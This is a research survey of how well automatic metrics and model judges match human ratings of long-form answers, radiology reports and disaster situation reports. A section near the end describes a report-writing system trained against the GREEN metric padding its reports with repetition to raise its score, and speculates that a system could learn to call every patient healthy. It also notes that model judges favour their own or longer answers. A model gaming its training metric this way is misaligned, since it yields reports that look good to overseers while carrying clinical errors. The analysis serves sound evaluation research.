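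The table shows how often four of these methods chose the same answer as the human judge. Guessing would score about 0.5. The "2021 system" is the one Krishna and colleagues built, and a dash means the researchers gave no result.

| Judgment and answers compared | Pairs | ROUGE | BERTScore | QAFactEval | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, expert judges | 129 | 0.58 | 0.57 | – | 0.68 |
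| Overall, WebGPT and human | 637 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Overall, two by WebGPT | 1,923 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Coherence, WebGPT and human | 496 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Coherence, 2021 system and human | 164 | 0.46 | 0.39 | – | 0.62 |
| Coherence, two by 2021 system | 194 | 0.48 | 0.69 | – | 0.49 |
| Factuality, WebGPT and human | 149 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Factuality, 2021 system and human | 151 | 0.40 | 0.39 | – | 0.68 |

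Two experts agreed with each other on overall quality 80% of the time, and two WebGPT annotators did so 73% of the time. No metric came close to the human agreement rate on either dataset. A metric could exceed these rates, though. If two annotators agree 73% of the time because each makes independent mistakes, a metric that made no mistakes would match either of them about 84% of the time.

On the experts' pairs, the rule of picking the longer answer scored 0.68, ahead of every metric except a GPT-3 model trained on thousands of human preferences, which scored 0.69. Longer answers can be better, especially if readers value completeness, but the rule fails when padding makes an answer harder to follow. On the coherence of WebGPT and human answers it scored 0.38, so picking the shorter answer would have been right 62% of the time. If a metric can't beat whichever rule suits the data, picking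 the longer answer or picking the shorter one, it has not been shown to measure anything besides length.

BERTScore's coherence results depended on which texts were compared. It scored 0.69 when both answers came from the 2021 system, run with different settings or documents, but only 0.39 when one was written by a human. Annotators found the human answer more coherent in 87% of those mixed pairs, but BERTScore often scored the machine's higher. It might therefore have helped the developers choose between two settings of their system while misleading them about how the system compared with people. The annotators' instructions also counted repetition as incoherence, so the 0.69 may partly reflect repetitive text and is weak evidence that BERTScore can detect whether an argument is logically connected.

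### How QAFactEval checks a text against its source

QAFactEval, which works quite differently from the similarity scores, did best on factuality. It builds on an idea used earlier in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), that a faithful summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a source that reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and a summary that wrongly says the Knicks beat the Bucks.

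1. The software picks out the noun phrases in the summary, such as "the Bucks".
2. A language model writes a question that each phrase should answer, here "Who did the Knicks beat?"
3. A question-answering model tries the question on the summary. If it finds no answer, the question is probably faulty, and the software drops it.
4. The model then looks for an answer in the source and finds "the Rockets". A question that the source can't answer scores zero.
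5. Another model rates how well "the Rockets" matches "the Bucks", giving 0.20 in this example. The final score is the average over all remaining questions.

The false summary shares four of its five words with the source's first sentence, so its ROUGE-1 score against that sentence would be 0.80. QAFactEval mainly tests the remaining word, which makes the summary false.

On six collections of news summaries, QAFactEval separated faithful summaries from unfaithful ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 77.8%, where guessing gives 50%. When Fabbri and colleagues limited the metric's questions to named entities, accuracy on their development data fell from 77.5% to 66.4%, because a summary contained only about three. Changing the question-answering model lowered accuracy by less than two points.

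The method can also mark the wrong words as errors. For the phrase "the Knicks", it might generate the question "Who beat the Bucks?", which repeats the summary's error. The source has no answer to that question, so "the Knicks" gets a zero too. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (2022) tested this by replacing the generated questions with ones written by people, and found that longer questions were more likely to contain errors from the summary. True statements can also fail. In an example from Fabbri and colleagues, a summary correctly says that a band will perform two shows, but the model wrongly predicted that the article contained no answer.

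For reports, a bigger limitation is that every question comes from the text being scored. The metric doesn't penalize omissions, so a report consisting of one well-supported sentence could get full marks. Fabbri and colleagues left out questions based on the source because such questions would mix faithfulness with relevance. Measuring coverage requires a separate test.

Xu and colleagues used the web documents that WebGPT had retrieved as the source. QAFactEval, which compared answers with those documents, scored 0.69 on factuality, while ROUGE and BERTScore, which did not use them, scored 0.46 and 0.48. WebGPT's annotators had also judged factuality by whether the documents supported the answer, so the result is about whether answers were supported by their sources, not whether they were true.

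QAFactEval's lead over the trained metrics is less secure. It scored 0.69, while a model given only the question and answer scored 0.63, and a version also given the documents scored 0.65. On 149 pairs, the gap between 0.69 and 0.63 is about nine pairs. QAFactEval was also no better than guessing at judging the coherence or overall quality of the same kind of answers, which is reasonable for a metric designed to check whether the documents support an answer.

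### Model judges on three kinds of question

*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared older metrics with several models prompted to act as judges, which the 2023 study didn't test. Seven language models answered questions from three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), ANTIQUE (open-ended questions from Yahoo Answers) and WikiEval (factual questions about Wikipedia pages). Annotators rated 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness.

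The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the human ratings, averaged over the seven models that wrote the answers. GPT-4o was given a detailed prompt.

| Dataset | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| WikiEval | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

These are simple averages of the paper's results for each model. The paper's own "average" row differs, sometimes by a lot. Its value for BERTScore on ANTIQUE, −0.24, is lower than the result for any of the seven models, so the row may come from pooling all the answers. In both calculations, the GPT-4o judge is far ahead on open-ended questions and the older metrics are slightly ahead on WikiEval.

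If a factual question has one main answer, good answers have to repeat much of the reference, which would explain the WikiEval result. Exact match, which checks whether the expected short answers appear in the text, also did well on ASQA. Its average correlation was 0.43, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 0.41 with a less detailed prompt. Within one report, overlap with a reference may be informative for a list of casualty figures but nearly useless for an analysis of why the relief effort was slow.

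Model judges had their own biases. They rarely gave long answers low scores, though human ratings did not show this pattern, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to fall as answers got longer. The judges could also favour their own writing. Claude's answers beat GPT-4o's 81% of the time with Claude 3.5 as judge, 66% with GPT-4o and 59% with Gemini 2.0. All three judges still ranked Claude first, GPT-4o second and Gemini third, so Xian and colleagues recommend relying on rankings more than on scores.

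Rankings are less stable when systems have similar scores. On WikiEval, changing the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, moved GPT-4o's answers between second and sixth place among ten systems. On ASQA, where scores were further apart, the same changes did not affect the ranking.

### Closely matched answers in English and Chinese

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, made the comparison harder by choosing human answers with similar votes or marks and generating others with two models of similar ability. The benchmark has 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers. The English questions come from Reddit, and the Chinese ones from mock university entrance exams and postgraduate entrance exams. Experts checked that each reference answer contained the necessary points. Annotators then chose the answer that covered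 more of those points, or declared a tie.

The researchers tested 17 metrics in the main comparison and added several later, including GPT-5 and the G-Eval procedure. The table shows the percentage of each metric's verdicts that matched the annotators'. A coin flip between the two answers would score somewhat below 50% because it would miss every tie.

| Method | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
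| Longer answer | 42.8 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| BERTScore | 54.1 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4o | 68.0 | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Human baseline | 83.3 | 76.5 | 79.9 |

ROUGE and BERTScore did little better than chance, even though the annotators judged the answers against a reference, which should have suited both metrics. GPT-5 scored just over a third of the way from ROUGE to the human baseline, which came from three annotators with doctorates. The length rule that had worked on Xu and colleagues' expert pairs did worse than chance in English.

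Ties explain a small part of the shortfall. GPT-4o recognised 9% of the English ties and 15% of the Chinese ones, but removing all ties raised its average accuracy only to 63.9%. In a sample of errors by two other models, the main causes were failing to identify key points and failing to penalise irrelevant or false material.

One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows how this happens. The question was how police find a fugitive, and the reference began with people the suspect relies on. Only the second answer suggested checking the suspect's friends and family, but GPT-4o credited the first with covering the suspect's connections and judged it better. Its explanation was fluent, and a reader who didn't check it against the first answer might well have believed it.

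The judge's settings can also sharply lower its score. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.7% at a temperature of 1 but 24.0% at a temperature of 0, where it got only 2.7% right in English. Guessing would do much better, so the model probably failed to return usable verdicts in most cases.

Fan, Ling and colleagues also tested newer models as judges on Xu and colleagues' expert data. GPT-5 reached 68.9%, GPT-4o 70.0% and the smaller open model Qwen2.5-32B 74.2%. Xu and colleagues' 2023 paper had reported 68% for picking the longer answer and 80% for agreement between experts. The two papers may not have used exactly the same pairs, but GPT-5 apparently did no better than picking the longer answer. Stronger models have come out since, and these results don't show how well they would do.

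### Preferences from a million votes

LFQA-HP-1M is much larger, with 1.3 million pairs of answers to about 300,000 questions, but its labels are weaker. Many come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred over another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Users may upvote a comment because it is funny or states a popular opinion, as well as for its quality. About 70% of the sample that Jahan and colleagues used for testing came from these two sites. The rest came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, and from the data that Xu and colleagues had compiled.

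Jahan and colleagues compared their nine-criterion statistical model with three language models used as judges, but didn't test how well ROUGE or BERTScore predict human preferences. The statistical model and Gemini 2.5 Flash each matched the human choice 68.3% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 68.4% and GPT-4o 69.4%. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine criteria raised its accuracy only to 69.8%.

That near-tie is a good argument for separate scores, because an evaluator can see which criterion an answer did better on. Prompted language models supplied several of the scores, including coherence and completeness, so the result doesn't show that language models are unnecessary.

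The judges were also inconsistent in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. GPT-4o ranked answer A above B, B above C, and then C above A in 4.7% of the cases tested, and Gemini did so in 15.3%. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human label, it picked the longer answer 59% of the time. Small spelling changes to important words reduced its accuracy by about a tenth.

How far these judges are from human performance is unclear. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied summaries of computer code and descriptions of code changes, found that combining divided human ratings into one label often made model judges appear to match or surpass people. Vote totals similarly combine the opinions of many unknown readers. Jahan and colleagues don't report how often an informed reader would agree with the votes, so an accuracy of 69% could be close to what is possible or well short of it.

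## Radiology reports: similar wording and clinical errors

Personal preference matters less in judging radiology reports than in judging long answers, where one expert may want completeness and another clarity. Each report describes one scan, and a radiologist has usually already written a report that can serve as the reference. The content divides into findings, such as fluid around the left lung or a heart of normal size. A second radiologist can count the missing, invented or wrong findings in a candidate report, and researchers can then check whether a metric's score falls as that count rises.

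Nearly every chest X-ray report covers the heart, lungs and bones, often in stock phrases, so two reports can share most of their words and still differ on whether the patient is ill.

### Reports written without the X-ray

Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, built baselines that ignore the image to test how far stock phrases alone could raise a score. One baseline found the training report with the best BLEU score and returned it for every patient. Another strung together the most frequent words using their most common pairings, which produced ungrammatical nonsense.

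The researchers compared these with three systems that generate reports from images, using 2,775 records from Indiana University. Besides BLEU and ROUGE-L, they used a program that looks for 14 kinds of observation, such as pneumonia or a fracture, and measured how often its labels for the candidate and the reference agreed.

| Method | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA&T (uses the image) | 0.105 | 0.298 | 0.870 |
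| MRA (uses the image) | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.874 |
| CDGPT2 (uses the image) | 0.107 | 0.311 | 0.863 |
| Same report for everyone | 0.130 | 0.277 | 0.910 |
| Frequent words joined up | 0.115 | 0.276 | 0.743 |

The fixed report scored higher than all three systems on BLEU and label accuracy, but slightly lower on ROUGE-L. The nonsense text also scored higher than all three on BLEU. The fixed report's high label accuracy is unimpressive because most patients have few of the 14 conditions. About 70% of these reports are normal, so a report with no abnormal findings gets most labels right.

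Babar and colleagues then shuffled each system's reports among the patients. SA&T's ROUGE-L fell only from 0.298 to 0.285 and its label accuracy from 0.870 to 0.862. Of the differences they tested between original and shuffled reports, only CDGPT2's fall in ROUGE-L was statistically significant. The systems had learned to write a typical report and made little use of the X-ray, which a developer would not have noticed from the original scores alone.

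### ReXVal: six radiologists count errors

Feiyang Yu and colleagues released ReXVal, now the usual dataset for testing radiology metrics, in 2023. It starts from 50 chest X-ray reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital collection, and pairs each with four candidates. The candidates are real reports on other patients. Four metrics, among them BLEU and BERTScore, each picked the report that most resembled the reference. Six radiologists then counted the errors in all 200 candidates, marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant, and sorted it into one of six categories:

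- a finding that the reference does not contain
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

Yu's team also developed RadCliQ, a formula that predicts the number of errors the radiologists counted from several other scores. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (2026) lists these scores as BLEU, BERTScore, a comparison of disease labels, and RadGraph F1, which compares the medical terms in two reports and how they are connected.

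*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) collects published Kendall correlations between these metrics and the total error counts in ReXVal, with the signs reversed so that a higher figure means better agreement. BLEU has a correlation of 0.35, BERTScore 0.49, ROUGE-L 0.56, RadGraph F1 0.57 and RadCliQ 0.61. ROUGE-L did almost as well as RadGraph F1, which was designed for radiology. ReXVal probably suits ROUGE-L because the texts are impressions, the short summaries of what the scan shows, and radiologists wrote both the candidates and the references. When texts are this short and similarly phrased, different wording often means different content.

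The radiologists' own counts varied. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu et al., 2024) calculated that two radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li et al., 2025) looked at each error category separately and found average correlations between radiologists of 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors. For insignificant errors, the correlations were −0.06 to 0.32, so in some categories the radiologists agreed no better than chance. Such correlations are unstable when errors are rare, and agreement on the total was much higher, at 0.81. Still, a metric that tracks the total may be wrong about which errors a report contains, and ReXVal is poorly suited to checking this because the radiologists did not record their reasons.

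### "Left" changed to "right"

A short invented report shows how the metrics differ:

"Moderate left pleural effusion. Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax. No focal consolidation. No acute fracture."

A pleural effusion is fluid around a lung, and anyone who plans to drain it needs to know which side it is on. If a candidate report changes only "left" to "right", the overlap scores stay high, as with the wrong death toll in the flood example, at 0.94 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, 0.87 for ROUGE-2 and 0.88 for BLEU. The correct report "Left pleural effusion, moderate. Normal heart size. No pneumothorax, focal consolidation or acute fracture" scores lower, with a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.87 and a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.43.

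Li and colleagues give a harder example, in which the candidate rewords the reference and also gets the side wrong. The reference is "Bilateral left greater than right pleural effusion", and the candidate is "Fluid accumulation on both sides of the chest, more on the right". The only word they share is "right". If the candidate correctly said "left", they would share only that word instead, and ROUGE-1 would be the same.

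**RadGraph F1** compares reports as graphs instead of as text. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the calculation. A trained model marks the clinical terms in each report as nodes and draws edges for the relations between them. Nodes match if their text and type agree, and edges match if they join the same terms with the same type of relation. The final score is the average of the F1 for nodes and the F1 for edges.

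Suppose the model finds four nodes in the effusion sentence: "moderate", "left", "pleural" and "effusion". It draws three edges, from "moderate" to "effusion", from "effusion" to "pleural" and from "left" to "pleural". If "right" replaces "left", three of the four nodes and two of the three edges still match, so the sentence scores (0.75 + 0.67) ÷ 2, or 0.71. This penalty is only slightly larger than ROUGE-1's for the same four words, because the side still counts as one term among several. Correct statements elsewhere in the report reduce the penalty further.

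The extractor also makes mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (2026) puts the extractor's F1 at about 0.73 to 0.82. A faithful paraphrase could therefore lose points, but an exact copy of the reference would still score 1 because the extractor would make the same mistakes on both texts. The paper slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1. Current X-ray systems score only about 0.15 to 0.49.

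**GREEN** is a model judge trained for radiology. Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of reports and then trained a smaller open model to produce the same kind of analysis. The model reads the reference and the candidate, counts the findings that match, and lists errors in ReXVal's six categories, with a short explanation of each. The score uses only the errors that the model considers significant:

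GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

If no findings match, the score is 0. In the example, if the model counts the four normal statements as matches and the wrong side as one significant error, GREEN is 4/5, or 0.80. If the report had contained five more correct statements about normal organs, GREEN would be 9/10, although the error would be just as dangerous. If the model counted only abnormal findings, there would be no matches and GREEN would be 0. The list of errors is more informative than the score here because it shows that the effusion is on the wrong side.

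**RadMatch**, from the radiology company Raidium, also uses a language model, but splits the work into three steps:

1. Extract. The model reads each report separately and breaks it into single findings. It records whether each is normal or abnormal, which side it is on, any measurements, and any change since an earlier scan. It also puts each finding into one of four tiers: critical, urgent, notable or routine. The tier can depend on why the doctor ordered the scan. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor suspected an embolism.
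2. Match. The model pairs findings that concern the same organ and the same abnormality, even if they contradict each other. One finding may match several, so "bilateral effusions" can match separate statements about the left and right lungs.
3. Grade. Fixed rules compare the side and whether the finding is normal. The model judges wording such as severity and diagnosis, and rules and model share the work on measurements and changes over time. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care.

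RadMatch's main score is the number of errors above the routine tier. These include missing findings, abnormal findings that the reference does not support, and matched findings with a major difference. In the example, the two effusion findings match because they describe the same abnormality, but they are on different sides, which RadMatch treats as a major difference. It therefore counts one significant error, however many correct sentences the report contains.

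The seriousness of naming the wrong side depends on the finding. Li and colleagues list reporting old left rib fractures as being on the right as a significant error. RadMatch treats a change of side as minor when both findings are routine, and it does not count minor differences as errors. If its model classed old fractures as routine, it would not count the same swap as an error. Specialists could reasonably disagree about this case, and neither a formula nor a better language model can settle it.

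### Four tests against radiologists

ReXVal's short impressions are an easy case. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, RadEvalExpert, which has 208 references, each with three candidates written by report-generating systems. Most are findings sections, which describe the scan in more detail than impressions do. RadPref, another X-ray dataset, has 100 references with two candidates each.

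Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT for CT scans, whose reports are longer and contain more measurements. They took reports on 100 chest and abdominal scans and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrite each report three times with between zero and seven planted errors. Two radiologists independently read each of the 300 rewritten reports without knowing which errors were planted. They logged 1,582 errors across 600 readings, and 57% of these were findings that the reference report did not support.

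The radiologists judged only 29% of the logged errors significant, although the researchers had intended every error they planted to be significant. An added finding is often harmless. Studies that plant errors therefore can't safely assume that all of them matter equally.

The table gives Kendall correlations with the radiologists' error counts, which cover all errors for ReXVal and significant errors for the other datasets. CRIMSON, another model judge, takes the patient's circumstances into account.

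| Metric | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
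| Between radiologists | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |

BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 are all close to useless by this measure on RadEvalExpert and the CT reports. The RadGraph F1 result suggests that comparing medical terms is not enough. RadCliQ drops from 0.61 on ReXVal, where Yu's team had fitted it, to 0.11 on RadEvalExpert and 0.04 on the CT reports.

Part of the collapse occurred because researchers pooled all the candidates when calculating the correlations, so a metric had to rank reports on different patients against each other. On MetricEval-BodyCT, the language model also used a different style for each scan, from terse notes to lists full of measurements. A terse style lowers word overlap whether or not the report contains errors.

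Xu and colleagues also compared only candidates for the same scan, and the general metrics did a little better. Correlations with significant errors were 0.16 for BERTScore and 0.15 for BLEU, compared with 0.20 for GREEN. On impressions alone, BERTScore and ROUGE were the two best metrics, at 0.23 and 0.22. These correlations are still weak, but they fit the pattern in ReXVal, where overlap was informative for short summaries. When Corbière and colleagues ran the same-scan comparison, BERTScore's correlation was only 0.06. Xu and colleagues note that earlier studies had computed BERTScore with different models and settings, so a published BERTScore can be hard to reproduce even on the same reports.

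RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert also shrinks in same-scan comparisons, from 0.27 to 0.10, so some of its pooled lead came from identifying scans that tend to produce many errors.

On the CT reports, RadMatch agreed with the radiologists on the number of significant errors slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.45 to 0.40). This reflects the radiologists' low agreement as much as RadMatch's performance. The radiologists agreed fairly well on the total number of errors (0.69), and RadMatch's agreement with them on that count was only 0.53.

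### What RadMatch adds to a simple count

The same team made RadMatch and the CT benchmark, so an outside test is useful. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran RadMatch on 100 X-ray reports from another dataset, RadEvalX. Its correlation with significant errors was 0.49, compared with 0.35 for GREEN, 0.28 for RadCliQ and 0.00 for BERTScore. Its correlation was also 0.49 on 200 reports from RadEvalExpert.

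Huang and colleagues also tried a baseline that counts the findings in both reports, since a report with more findings has more chances to be wrong. On the full RadEvalExpert set, this count had a correlation of 0.21 with significant errors, slightly above GREEN's 0.19 and well above BERTScore's 0.04. On RadEvalX, GREEN did much better, with a correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.12 for the count. A modest correlation with error counts may reflect the size of a report more than its accuracy. Similarly, some metrics for long answers did no better than picking the longer answer.

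RadMatch clearly beats the count, but most of the agreement seems to come from asking a capable model to count the errors rather than from RadMatch's three steps. Corbière and colleagues gave the same language model both reports and asked only for the number of significant errors. This scored 0.81 on ReXVal, compared with 0.79 for the full procedure, and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert, compared with 0.52. On the CT reports, it did slightly worse for significant errors and clearly better for total errors. GREEN's plain error count had likewise reached 0.79 on ReXVal in 2024, well above the 0.63 of its published score, which divides by the number of findings.

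The extra steps produce a record that a person can check. Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 scans and confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They agreed less often with its ratings of significance, downgrading 25 of 100 errors that it had rated significant. The radiologists saw RadMatch's decision before giving their own, which may have made them more inclined to agree, so these figures measure how often reviewers accept its decisions, not how often it would agree with an independent reading.

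### Planted errors and rewordings in CT reports

Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTest-Metric*, tested sensitivity to errors more directly. They had a language model insert one, two or more errors into real chest CT reports, mainly by swapping left and right or reversing negations, and then scored each altered report against the original.

With multiple errors, BERTScore fell by about 0.02, RadGraph F1 by 0.40 and GREEN by 0.61. GREEN fell by only 0.08 with a single error and by 0.13 with two. The 0.08 drop is what its formula would give for one significant error among twelve findings. A reader might consider a report with a GREEN score of 0.92 nearly perfect, even though it could place a tumour on the wrong side.

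BERTScore's compressed scale makes its fall of about 2% after multiple factual errors look smaller than it is, but the metric is also sensitive to harmless rewording, as Fu and colleagues found. When Sharma and colleagues had a model reword generated reports without changing their meaning, BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR (another overlap metric) and BERTScore all fell, by between 1% and 49%. BERTScore therefore fell by at least 1% after rewording, although this test used different texts from the one with factual errors.

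Rewording changed RadGraph F1 scores even more erratically, from a 42% fall to a 69% rise depending on the system that wrote the reports. GREEN was among the steadiest metrics, together with CRG, which compares only disease labels. But a metric can be steady because it ignores most of the text, and CRG's scores correlated negatively with clinicians' ratings of 175 reports. The correlation with those ratings was 0.70 for GREEN, 0.53 for RadGraph F1, and between 0.26 and 0.35 for the four general metrics.

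GREEN looks much better on CT when judged by these clinicians' ratings than by its 0.16 on MetricEval-BodyCT. Sharma and colleagues chose the system-written reports on which the metrics disagreed most, while Corbière and colleagues used edited copies of the references. The errors in the edited copies are fewer and easier to miss, so GREEN may be good at recognising a bad CT report but poor at ranking reports that are mostly right. Sharma and colleagues did not independently check that their language model had inserted the requested errors or that its rewordings kept the meaning.

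### A normal report for every patient

Corbière and colleagues revisited the 2021 question of whether generated reports are better than a text written without the scan. Their baseline was a fixed template containing only normal findings, and they used RadMatch to count significant errors instead of matching words. They tested 10 systems for chest X-rays and 13 for CT.

X-ray reporting systems have improved since 2021. On MIMIC-CXR, the template averaged 2.53 significant errors per report, and the best system, CheXagent-2, averaged 2.08. Three of the ten systems did significantly better than the template on that dataset. But across three X-ray datasets, only 6 of 30 results were better than the template's, so it is still not trivial to beat.

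CT systems made significantly more errors than the template in 38 of 41 results, by as many as 3.2 per report. Only two systems made fewer errors than the template, both on one chest dataset, CT-RATE, where the best system made 1.67 errors per report and the template made 2.11.

The reason is that a template's only mistakes are missed findings. To beat it, a system has to find more abnormalities than it invents. On most CT datasets, the systems recovered at most a quarter of the significant findings and added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported ones per report. Some of these were clearly repeated regardless of what the scan showed. The system Merlin reported a past hysterectomy in 84% of the scans in one dataset, including 86% of those whose reference report described a prostate.

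A fluent CT report can therefore contain more significant errors than a fixed template. But this count treats all significant errors alike. The template misses every tumour and embolism, and a doctor might well prefer a system that finds half of them and wrongly reports a few harmless cysts. The comparison shows which report has more errors, but judging which is safer would require weighting the errors differently.

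RadMatch also depends on the reference report, because it treats any finding missing from the reference as absent from the patient. A system that notices something the radiologist left out is therefore marked wrong. In one example from CT-RATE, a system reported a tube running into the stomach of a patient on a ventilator. The reference did not mention one, but such a patient could easily have one. Corbière and colleagues estimated how much these omissions could matter on two CT datasets. Even the most favourable result would match the template only if 43% to 69% of its unsupported claims were excused. Radiologists' omissions are unlikely to explain that many, but someone would have to check the scans to find out how many they do explain.

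### When the metric becomes the training target

A metric that works for comparing finished systems can fail once developers train a system to score higher on it. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the metric GREEN in place of radiologists' preferences to train CheXagent, a system that writes X-ray reports, because radiologists are too expensive to judge tens of thousands of reports. CheXagent wrote four reports for each X-ray, and GREEN scored them against the radiologist's report. Training then made CheXagent more likely to write reports like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write reports like the lowest-scoring one.

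The preferred reports were about 7% longer on average than the rejected ones, and training can amplify this small difference. With most of the training methods, higher GREEN scores came with longer reports. According to Corbière and colleagues, reports became up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

Repeating correct findings could raise a report's GREEN score. In the effusion example, four matched findings and one error gave 0.80. If the candidate repeated its four correct statements and the scoring model counted them again, the score would rise to 8/9, or 0.89, even though the effusion would still be on the wrong side. This repetition could emerge without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever raises the score, and repeating that the heart is normal is easier than finding a small tumour.

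Hein and colleagues proposed a correction that divides the score by the report's relative length:

LC-GREEN = GREEN ÷ max(candidate words ÷ reference words, 1)

A report that scores 0.90 at twice the length of the reference would drop to 0.45, while a short report keeps its score. This adjustment removes the reward for padding, but it also penalises a system for describing a real finding in more detail.

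When the researchers replaced GREEN with BERTScore, they saw no link between score and length. The average BERTScore stayed around 0.87 to 0.88 in nearly every run. Systems trained on reports chosen with BERTScore still improved on some clinical measures. A weak metric can apparently help when it is used only to separate the best and worst of four reports on the same X-ray, which is much easier than determining whether a particular report is safe.

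RadMatch does not reward repetition, because it counts errors and gives no credit for extra correct statements. However, the normal template has the fewest significant errors on most CT datasets, so a CT system trained only to reduce those errors might learn to report every patient as healthy.

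## Disaster situation reports: complete headings and missing figures

A situation report, or sitrep, gives relief agencies the latest figures on an emergency and describes what people need, who is responding, and where the gaps are. Like a radiology report, it covers an expected list of topics, so a system can produce a report that looks right from little information about the event.

Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 professional reports with 261 generated ones on Cyclone Idai (2019), Hurricanes Irma and Maria and the Puebla earthquake (all 2017), and the Kerala floods (2018). The professional reports came from ReliefWeb, a public site where the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), the Red Cross federation, UNICEF and others publish. Two DeepSeek models generated the other reports, each report from a sample of up to 400 English-language tweets posted on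 one day of the disaster. Kumar ran each model with two prompts, a general one and one that listed the topics on which the reports would be scored and asked for them as headings. This made four systems, all from one family of models.

### Fifteen slots

Kumar based the list of topics, or slots, on what professionals write. A DeepSeek model read the 56 Idai reports and labelled the kinds of information in each, which produced 1,360 labels. Software grouped these into 382 clusters, and Kumar reviewed the 25 that occurred in the most reports and merged them into 15 slots:

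- casualties, displacement, and damage
- health, food, water and sanitation, shelter, and education
- needs, response actions, access constraints, coordination, and funding
- the sources of the information, and the report's own date, number and issuing organisation

The list is incomplete. The clusters that Kumar did not review held 57% of the labels. Logistics and the protection of civilians have no slots of their own, and no slot records whether a report marks a figure as unconfirmed.

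A model judge then reads a report and marks each slot as absent (0), partial (0.5) or present (1), citing a passage as evidence. Kumar calls the average "operational completeness":

completeness = sum of the slot scores ÷ number of slots with a usable verdict

Suppose a flood report has nine slots present, four partial and two absent. Its completeness is (9 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 15, or 0.73. If the judge returns an unreadable verdict for one of the absent slots, that slot drops out and the score rises to 11 ÷ 14, or 0.79. Such gaps can be frequent and can affect some kinds of report more than others. For the slot on the report's date and issuer, one of the four judges, Qwen3.8 Flash, gave no usable verdict on 28 of the 56 professional Idai reports, but on only 3 of the 102 generated ones.

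Completeness is a form of coverage. The judge does not check the content against any outside record, so a report that gives 120 deaths instead of 12 fills the casualties slot equally well.

### A near tie on Cyclone Idai

With Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge, the best of the four systems averaged 0.827 on Idai and the professionals 0.821, a gap of less than a tenth of one slot. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.049 to 0.059, so either could be slightly ahead. The best system had received the list of slots as headings, but credit for empty headings does not explain the near tie. Its score fell only to 0.824 when Kumar removed credit for headings with little or nothing under them.

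The other three judges scored the professionals above every system. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, gave the professionals 0.845 and the best system 0.819. The professionals' average also depends on what counts as a sitrep. Three of the 56 Idai documents are short snapshots that were not meant to cover everything, and without them the professionals' average under Gemini rises to 0.834, above every system.

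The judges also read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut off 30 of the 56 professional reports on Idai. When Kumar had Gemini read 12 truncated reports from three disasters in full, their completeness scores rose by an average of 0.056. If the 30 Idai reports gained as much, the professional average would rise by about 0.03, several times the systems' lead. On the other hand, Kumar's choice of slots may favour the professionals, since the slots came from the professional reports on Idai. And on Kerala, Luna gave the 20 generated reports an average of 0.800 and the professional reports 0.743, though there were only seven professional reports.

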